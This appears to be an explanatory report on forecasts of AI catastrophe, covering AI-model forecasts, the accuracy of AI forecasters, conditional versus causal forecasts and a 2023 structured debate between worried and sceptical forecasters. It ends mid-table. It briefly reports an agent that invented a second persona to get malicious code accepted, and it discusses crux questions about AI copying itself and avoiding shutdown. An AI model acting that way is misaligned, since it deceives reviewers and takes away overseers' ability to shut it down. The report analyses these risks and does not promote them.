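In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the pages it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

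The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the median forecast of the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with at most one from each model family. At the launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table compares their forecasts on 10 September, as reported by the institute, with those that LEAP's experts gave three or four months earlier. Both sets of forecasts used the same threshold for catastrophe.

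| Forecasters and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe caused by AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of the LEAP experts. The models' 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022. But the models learn from human writing and search the web, where the XPT's figures are easy to find, so the match is not independent support for the XPT experts' estimate.

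The median also hides a large disagreement. For 2050, the median was 6%, but the estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' estimates must average 6%. Neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the estimates were therefore roughly similar, while Opus 5's was much lower. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately, because only two companies made the four models and probably trained them on much of the same text.

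The institute also asks how the risk depends on AI progress. The models forecast the highest ECI score of any AI six months later, on 10 March 2027, and their median forecast was 176. Each model then estimated the risk assuming a higher score, its own 75th percentile, which its forecast gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the estimated risk of AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high as before. That ratio would raise the median risk forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

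The 42% increase in the models' forecasts is smaller than the increase among LEAP's experts, whose median for 2030 roughly tripled when they assumed rapid progress. But it is quite large given that the models' forecasts were based on a much weaker assumption. LEAP's rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, whereas a high ECI score in March 2027 leaves almost four years in which progress could still slow down.

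The factor of 1.42 is hard to interpret because each model assumed a different score. Suppose two models both forecast a score of 176, but one puts its 75th percentile at 178 and the other at 184. The first then assumes a score 2 points above its forecast, and the second assumes one 8 points above. The second model's risk estimate may therefore rise more even if both models add the same risk for each extra point. If every model assumed the same score, the results would show more clearly how much each one's risk estimate rises with faster progress.

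### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI forecasting has improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still somewhat more accurate than the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. For the top system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to one side about 41% of the time. The result is compatible with equal accuracy or with a modest advantage for either side.

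Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone. They normally discuss their forecasts in teams and keep updating them, which makes the forecasts more accurate. The institute had itself warned that comparing new AI systems with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

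Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the latest market price, which serves as the crowd's probability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 ForecastBench forecasts, compared each entry with the market price. Of the 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given. None was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of entries, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. It also compared the institute's own baseline models, which lack the tools that other entrants use, with and without the price. Without the price, they scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% earns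 50 points. With it, they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it.

This is a problem for AIRO because no market can reliably price human catastrophe by 2050, for the same reasons that the XPT couldn't reward accuracy about 2100. AIRO's models can search the web, so they should do better than the baseline models did without a market price. But on AI catastrophe, they can find mostly human estimates, which disagree widely.

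Metaculus runs a fairer contest, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. They were still stronger as individuals in summer 2026, when four of the ten beat every AI system.

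de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also describes a change of mind. A year earlier, the forecaster had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now considers the two close. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company, though the Metaculus results support the same conclusion. The best systems mostly come from specialist companies. Alexander puts general-purpose models, the kind AIRO uses, about six months behind them.

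By late 2026, the best AI systems were therefore about as good as top human forecasters at ordinary short-range questions. This is weak evidence about whether they can estimate the risk of catastrophe, because Brier scores, as in the XPT, hardly reflect judgement about very unlikely events. If the true risk by 2030 is 0.47% and a model gives 0.1%, its Brier score is on average only about 0.000014 worse than if it had given the true risk. The best model on ForecastBench in October 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, which is several thousand times larger than that difference.

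According to Alexander, the institute tested AI models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which assume that something is true, than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. The researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and expected it to improve gradually. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is therefore probably less reliable than its other figures.

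The models' forecasts of the ECI itself could add further error. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 models on quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, such as the number of infections in an epidemic. They asked for a range of possible values and scored the whole range. In simulated epidemics, the more capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop, the more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61.

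The same thing happened with records of real measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962. More capable models were better at forecasting cases two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks, because they projected the growth too far, which made the top of their range much too high. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models tested, forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. Its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

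Merrill and colleagues asked models about the same simulated worlds in two ways, and found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of quantities. Scoring only yes-or-no answers hides this weakness. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, so a model's high score there doesn't show that it can forecast a range for the ECI. If AIRO's models put their 75th percentile too high, a result at that level has less than a one-in-four chance, and the 1.42 overstates the effect of a one-in-four result.

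This error may be small because AIRO's models are newer than the ones in the study. The ECI may also rise by a fairly steady number of points each year, like the straight-line series that capable models handled well. When AI systems have forecast AI progress before, they have mostly underestimated it, because the growth didn't stop.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Whatever makes AI progress fast may also make it dangerous. A forecast that assumes fast progress, such as one based on LEAP's rapid scenario, includes that danger, so it doesn't show how much risk the speed itself causes.

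Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI companies will race each other. Progress has an 80% chance of being fast if they race and a 20% chance if they don't. Suppose also that racing companies skip safety checks, so the risk of catastrophe is 9% with a race and 1% without one, however fast AI improves. The table shows the probability of each combination of racing and speed, and the risk of catastrophe in each.

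| Situation | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% likely, 9% risk | 10% likely, 9% risk |
| No race | 10% likely, 1% risk | 40% likely, 1% risk |
| Average risk | 7.4% | 2.6% |

Speed has no effect on risk in this example, but fast progress usually means there is a race. Someone who knows only that progress will be fast is therefore correct to make a conditional forecast of 7.4%, almost three times the figure for slow progress. If a government slowed progress but the companies kept racing and skipping safety checks, the risk would stay at 9%.

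Comparing fast and slow progress can also understate the danger that speed adds. A serious accident might lead governments to halt AI development, so progress would be slow because AI had proved dangerous. That would raise the risk in the slow cases.

The biorisk study has a similar problem. An AI that matched expert virologists by early 2026 would probably also be unusually good at planning, programming and explaining laboratory work. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% includes the danger from all those abilities, so removing the virology knowledge from a model might not bring the risk back to 0.3%. The effect of safeguards is also uncertain, because governments may be more likely to require DNA companies to check their customers after a near miss, when the underlying danger is higher than usual.

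According to Alexander, a forecaster can get closer to a causal forecast by including more of the circumstances in the assumption. For example, comparing fast and slow progress within the "race" row of the table shows that speed makes no difference. With ten such circumstances, each either present or absent, a forecaster would have to consider 1,024 combinations. That is too much work for a person, but AI can do it fairly easily. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important circumstance, and nobody has yet published a study of how well it works.

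The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations, to test AI's causal forecasts. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the measured effect with an AI's forecast. They can't check a forecast about slower AI progress this way, because they can't rerun history. Alexander thinks the game could provide preliminary evidence of how well AI distinguishes causal questions from conditional ones, even though the real world is harder to forecast.

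A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a causal forecast. Conditional forecasts are enough to test whether disagreement about the speed of AI progress explains the gap between experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates, provided both groups imagine similar circumstances. If experts assume that fast progress comes from a reckless race, and superforecasters assume it comes from a lucky discovery by careful companies, their estimates will differ even if they would agree about each case. A questionnaire can reduce this problem by describing the circumstances in detail, but no description can cover everything that people will imagine.

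## A structured debate between worried and unworried forecasters

People in a debate, unlike people filling in a questionnaire, can ask each other what they are imagining. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's views fairly and both look for evidence that would change their minds.

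The XPT had measured the disagreement a year earlier, but its participants had dozens of other questions to answer. This project focused mainly on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median forecast was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or had different outlooks on the world. The explanation about 2030 is closest to the idea that beliefs about the speed of AI progress explain beliefs about its risk.

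### Who took part and what they did

The organisers chose the sceptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the people they found also had good forecasting records.

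"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than in Ord's work. It covered extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over billions of people would not count.

The sceptics first read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The rest of the debate took place in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

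Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, mostly by tiny amounts. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%.

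### Whether they understood each other

Critics of the XPT had suggested that superforecasters were unworried because they had never heard the arguments properly. This project gave them much more time and better-informed opponents, but their median forecast hardly changed.

In a survey at the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the sceptics' case closely matched what the sceptics wrote themselves, and the reverse was mostly true. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The omission is significant because that argument is the mirror image of the sceptics' own main argument.

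Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. People can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But misunderstanding could hardly explain a more than hundredfold gap in forecasts between people who could describe each other's reasoning this well.

### How to measure a crux

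In this project, a crux was a near-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

The question that did most to reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, all outside a controlled environment. The table gives the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

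| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael gave the figures in the first three rows, and the organisers calculated the last row from them. For Yael, the calculation is 31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4% = 22.9%.

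The gap would grow if evaluators found the abilities and shrink if they didn't. To average the two results, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's probabilities of the event by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is 22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, slightly more than this simple average implies. Their measure of disagreement equals the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it reflects ratios as well as percentage points.

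The gap shrinks on average only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the event is. People who expected evidence to move their own estimates in a particular direction, on average, would already have moved them. If both had given the event the same chance, the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. The measure is therefore well suited to testing the speed explanation, which holds only if people disagree about near-term events that matter for risk.

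A second calculation gives a similar answer. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% and changed nothing else, Yael's risk estimate would fall from 22.9% to 21.1%. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5%, Blake's estimate would rise from 0.200% to 0.204%. Agreeing on what evaluators will find would therefore close less than a tenth of the gap between their risk estimates.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe two hypothetical forecasters who disagree only about how fast AI will progress. One puts the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but one gives that transformation a 1% chance and the other 44%. Once 2030 arrives, they would agree almost completely. The question of whether AI transforms the economy by then therefore scores 99% of the highest possible value, far more than any question the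 real participants found.

### Different expectations for 2030

For some of the events, the table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that the event happens by 2030 and of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does.

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
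| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% |
| AI needs 100 times less computing for the same results, within one month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| AI writes better AI software and deploys it, unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
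| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

The sceptics expected slower progress on most of these, but their forecasts for programming and mathematics were higher than the concerned group's. More importantly, having both groups assume the same event did little to bring their risk estimates together. The concerned group's figure was still between 25 and about 200 times the sceptics'. METR's later pilot study, which asked experts and superforecasters to assume much faster AI progress, found a similar gap in their forecasts of upheaval.

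A positive finding on the evaluators' question would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, which would close much of the gap when measured as a ratio. But the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, so most of the convergence that Rosenberg and colleagues expect would come from a negative one, after which the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 22.8%. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. No other question due by 2030 would remove more than 3% of the disagreement for the median pair.

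Some pairs would resolve more of their disagreement by learning the answer to a single question. Riley, in the concerned group, gave the evaluators' finding a 55% chance, while the sceptic Flint gave it 1%, and the answer would settle about 23% of their disagreement. For another pair, the question about AI writing and deploying better AI would settle 22%. The speed of AI progress, broadly defined, may therefore matter a good deal to some pairs' disagreements, even though it matters little for the typical pair.

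Topics that often dominate public argument turned out to be poor cruxes. The answers to six questions would not change the forecast of the median person on either side. These questions included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether AI would write academic reviews and popular phone apps on its own.

Other answers would push the groups further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their own risk estimates. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, and the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Both groups thought this unlikely, so the probable result is that the researchers stay worried, the concerned group becomes slightly more worried, and the gap grows. For the median pair, disagreement was expected to increase by about 10%, twice as much as the best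 crux would reduce it.

Speed may explain more than the 5% suggests. The organisers asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change minds much more. Forecasters can also learn only so much from seven years of evidence about the following 70. And a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever moving above 1%, so their expected changes have to be small, and they may seem to have little to learn from the near future even if they are quite wrong about it.

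### Cruxes that events have already answered

The answer to the question about famous mathematics problems is in substance already yes, more than three years early. The question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two lists, David Hilbert's from 1900 and the Millennium Prize list. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. LEAP's similar question depends on the Clay institute, but this one requires only that a panel of researchers agree that prompting an AI produced the key pieces of a solution.

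Few people expected an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, even shortly before it appeared. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that someone at dinner the night before asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. The sceptics' 2023 forecast of 20% was closer to the truth than the concerned group's 10%. This is only one question, but if the concerned group were worried because it foresaw faster progress, we would expect its forecast to have been the higher one.

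Judging by the participants' own answers, the result should also change their forecasts very little. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. The median sceptic would put it at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't. If the participants have kept to those answers, the gap between the two groups is still about 20 points.

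Participants may not have changed their estimates in the way they predicted. In ten-minute forecasts, concerned participants said that several proposed US policies on AI would hardly alter their estimates, but some of them then lowered their estimates substantially because politicians had begun to pay attention. Nobody asked participants in 2023 to imagine AI solving a Millennium problem in 88 hours, and how AI achieves something can be more alarming than the achievement itself.

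Other questions are closer to an answer than their 2030 deadlines suggest. In the summer of 2026, a team of AI systems almost tied with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, which is near the standard set in the question about AI forecasting. Another crux was whether a developer would disable or destroy an expensive AI system for seeking power, which could include trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf. The agent in Christiano's example, which invented a second persona to get malicious code accepted, seems to fit that description, but the question would resolve yes only if the developer had shut the system down because of it. Christiano is also one of the five alignment researchers in the question about halved estimates, and his warning in Toronto of a high risk of takeover within three years gives little sign that he is becoming more optimistic.

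The participants' estimates in the report all date from 2023. LEAP surveys a much larger group and uses a different definition of catastrophe, so its results can't show whether these 22 people have changed their minds. Asking them again would be a good test of the speed explanation, because their old answers imply how much each person's estimate should have changed.

### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

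Both groups expected AI to pass the 95%-of-domains threshold, the organisers' definition of powerful AI, by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The gap in their risk estimates therefore can't be explained by sceptics expecting AI to stay weak.

The two groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

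The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Even if AI could do 95% of mental work, the other 5% might include many important tasks that still needed people, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills have generally been harder for machines than reasoning, and an AI would need them to control resources in the real world. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. One sceptic, called James, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

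The worried and unworried forecasters still disagree about speed, but in the stage after AI overtakes people at most mental work. Benchmark results before 2030 may provide little evidence about how long that stage will last.

The groups' forecasts of a wider set of bad outcomes fit this account. The organisers counted extinction caused by AI, the human population falling by more than half, and a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's forecasts of such an outcome for the first two centuries and for the rest of the millennium.

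| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The figures of 40% and 30% for bad outcomes over 1,000 years come from the last row. The sceptics thought AI was quite likely to cause serious harm eventually, but the two groups had different harms in mind, at least for this century. The concerned group's medians for the three routes to extinction by 2100 add up to 15.5%, and the sceptics' add up to about 0.05%. Almost all of the sceptics' 7.6% came from a halved population or widespread misery. The organisers didn't ask separately about extinction after 2100, so the similar 1,000-year totals don't show that the groups would agree about the risk of extinction over that period.

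The difficulty of killing every last person explains part of the gap. The organisers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the median forecast was 32% in the worried group and 1% among the sceptics. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. It suggests that the sceptics' doubts went well beyond whether AI could reach people in remote places.

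Economic growth was the only long-range question strongly connected to the dispute. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Across all 22 people, growth forecasts had a correlation of 0.72 with estimates of existential risk. This correlation is weaker evidence for the speed explanation than it appears, because the organisers deliberately recruited two extreme groups, and anything on which the groups differed would produce a high correlation.

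When participants assumed that the growth would happen, the medians were 26% and 0.5%, so agreeing about growth would leave most of the gap in place. Ten participants thought the growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Vincent, in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% if the growth occurred, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy would also be able to destroy the world. Stella, in the same group, put it at 1%. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

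### Outlook and the burden of proof

The two sides also started from different assumptions. A concerned participant called Teshi described the sceptics as assuming success by default. The sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities. Teshi's side did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive.

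Forecasters can reach very different estimates depending on whether they treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several steps. If one forecaster thinks catastrophe requires five failures, each with a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. If another thinks survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. Neither forecaster gives any single step an extreme probability. Better evidence about one step, such as the date of AGI, would leave most of the difference between their estimates.

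Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people could live safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

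The two groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, by 2030, the XPT's superforecasters would raise their median estimate of extinction risk to at least 5%. If that happened, the median sceptic's own estimate would move to 1%. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was the one about alignment researchers, which the median sceptic considered irrelevant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they respect as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply copy it.

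Commenters on the institute's summary argued over who has the burden of proof. One pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can cite the historical record, while a worried person has to explain why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned group used long theoretical arguments because its position required them, not because its members especially liked theory. A superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT agreed but didn't think this justified the arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

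Some history supports the concerned group, since many large animals died out after humans arrived. But one member of the group lowered an estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that other human species had fared less badly than the member had thought.

The evidence that outlook explains the gap is mostly observations about how people argued. Another commenter suggested a better test, which is whether the concerned group also trusts many-step arguments on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only about AI, the difference is not one of general outlook and may be special pleading.

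### A selected sample and disputed wording

With 11 people on each side, a few unusual answers could change the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the participants, with some people appearing more than once, and recalculating the rankings. A few of the top questions stayed near the top, but much of the order below them was noise. They defend the small size as necessary to get many hours from each person.

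The sceptics' failure to change their minds is also weaker evidence than it looks. The superforecaster in the comments thought that an argument that fails to persuade so many careful people is probably a poor one. A participant in the project replied that the organisers had picked these people because they disagreed with it. The sceptics had also kept their estimates below 1% through months of debate in the XPT, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. One of the two experts among the sceptics answered that the sceptics could still have raised their estimates by a few percentage points, but didn't. Both are right, but the result is better evidence of how committed sceptics respond to 80 hours of argument than of how a typical superforecaster would.

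Even the best crux could be read in different ways. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post to the forum LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown meant. It could mean renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone deleted one, or it could mean breaking into secure private computing centres, which would be far harder. Another commenter asked whether AI would have "displaced humans" if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well. Different readings of that phrase may explain some of the 405-year gap between the groups' answers.

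Participants who read a question the same way could still draw opposite conclusions. Most people thought it would be bad news if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but Ume, in the concerned group, would respond by lowering an estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to do these things would hide them, so one that openly demonstrated them was probably aligned with human interests.

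Rosenberg and colleagues concede that expectations affect how people interpret a question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. If both pictured the same event, they might give it the same risk. The researchers say more precise questions would reduce this problem but not remove it. Estimates also varied with the time spent on a question. When asked to assume that AI had caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the concerned group gave a median risk of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

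## How much of the disagreement speed can account for

Most of the gap between the worried and unworried debaters remained when both sides assumed the same event, so speed can't explain all of it. Speed could still explain part of the gap, and a simple formula shows how much. Demographers use this formula to compare death rates. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of any given age are more likely to die there, and the formula separates the two effects.

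### Splitting a gap into two parts

Take two groups of forecasters, 1 and 2. For each scenario *s* (slow, moderate or rapid progress), let *p*₁(*s*) be the probability that group 1 gives the scenario, and *r*₁(*s*) the risk of catastrophe that group 1 sees if it happens. Let *p*₂(*s*) and *r*₂(*s*) be the same quantities for group 2. The difference between the groups' overall risk estimates is then

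Gap = Σ [*p*₂(*s*) − *p*₁(*s*)] × ½[*r*₁(*s*) + *r*₂(*s*)] + Σ [*r*₂(*s*) − *r*₁(*s*)] × ½[*p*₁(*s*) + *p*₂(*s*)]

where Σ means adding up the results for all the scenarios. The sum before the middle plus sign is the speed part. It multiplies each difference in speed beliefs by the average of the two groups' conditional risks. The sum after it is the conditional-risk part, which multiplies each difference in conditional risk by the average of the two speed beliefs. Together they equal the gap exactly.

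The table gives three invented groups. As before, each cell shows the speed belief times the conditional risk.

| Invented group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% × 1% | 30% × 2% | 10% × 10% | 2.2% |
| Group 2 | 10% × 1% | 30% × 3% | 60% × 12% | 8.2% |
| Group 3 | 55% × 4% | 30% × 10% | 15% × 20% | 8.2% |

Group 2's estimate is 6 percentage points higher than group 1's. Differences in the expected speed of progress account for 5 of those points (−50% × 1% for slow progress, 0 for moderate progress and 50% × 11% for rapid progress). Differences in conditional risk account for the other point (30% × 1% for moderate progress and 35% × 2% for rapid progress). Speed therefore explains 83% of the gap.

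Group 3's estimate is also 6 points above group 1's, but speed accounts for only about 0.6 points of that gap (−5% × 2.5% + 5% × 15%), or about 10%.

The two parts can also cancel out. Ben and Cleo, the invented forecasters from the start, both put the risk at 5%. By this formula, Ben's expectation of faster progress alone would put his estimate 5.25 points above Cleo's, but her higher conditional risks raise hers by the same amount.

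Using averages is a convention. The speed part of the gap between groups 1 and 2 would be 4.5 points if we used group 1's conditional risks and 5.5 points if we used group 2's. The average is a fair compromise, but shares such as 83% are only approximate.

In the debate, Blake and Yael disagreed about whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If we compare scenarios with and without that finding, their different expectations explain 0.9 of the 22.7 points between their risk estimates, or 4%. The concerned group thought explosive economic growth by 2070 was 43% likely, and the sceptics thought it was 2% likely. A rough calculation from the group medians suggests that this difference explains about 11% of the gap between the groups' risk estimates. Each calculation covers only one event, so disagreement about speed as a whole could explain more.

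### The largest gap that speed alone could produce

No published survey reports both two groups' beliefs about the speed of AI progress and their estimates of catastrophe under each scenario, so nobody can yet apply the formula to experts and superforecasters. We can still calculate the most that speed could explain. LEAP's median expert put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If two groups share those conditional risks, each group's overall risk must lie between 2% and 10%. Their estimates can therefore differ by at most a factor of five, which happens when one group is certain of slow progress and the other is certain of rapid progress.

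The table compares this limit with the gaps in the XPT and the debate. The last column shows how many times larger each gap is than speed alone could make it.

| Risk by 2100 | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio | Ratio ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, XPT | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| AI extinction, XPT | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Existential catastrophe, debate | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 33 |

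Disagreement about the speed of AI progress could in principle explain nearly all of the gap between the XPT's groups on catastrophe, but the groups disagreed far less about speed than that would require. In the debate, even that impossibly large disagreement about speed would leave a 33-fold gap on catastrophe.

The limit depends on how dangerous the median LEAP expert thinks each scenario is. Two people who both thought rapid progress almost certainly fatal and slow progress almost harmless could differ much more in their estimates if they expected different speeds. Rosenberg and colleagues' hypothetical pair disagreed only about speed, yet their estimates were 1% and 40%. The limit also changes with the date. For catastrophe by 2030, LEAP's experts gave 1% and 0.08%, so speed alone could produce a 12.5-fold gap, still well short of the 35-fold gap in the XPT.

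Only the first row of the table compares estimates of the same outcome. LEAP's figures are for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the experts might think that rapid progress multiplies the risk of extinction by more than five. If they thought it multiplied that risk by eight, the limit would be just large enough to account for the XPT's gap on extinction.

Medians cause another problem. The limit holds if every member of both groups accepts the 2% and the 10%, but it can fail if those are only the groups' medians. Imagine a group of three:

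| Invented person | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Expects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 0% | 10% | Slow, for certain | 0% |
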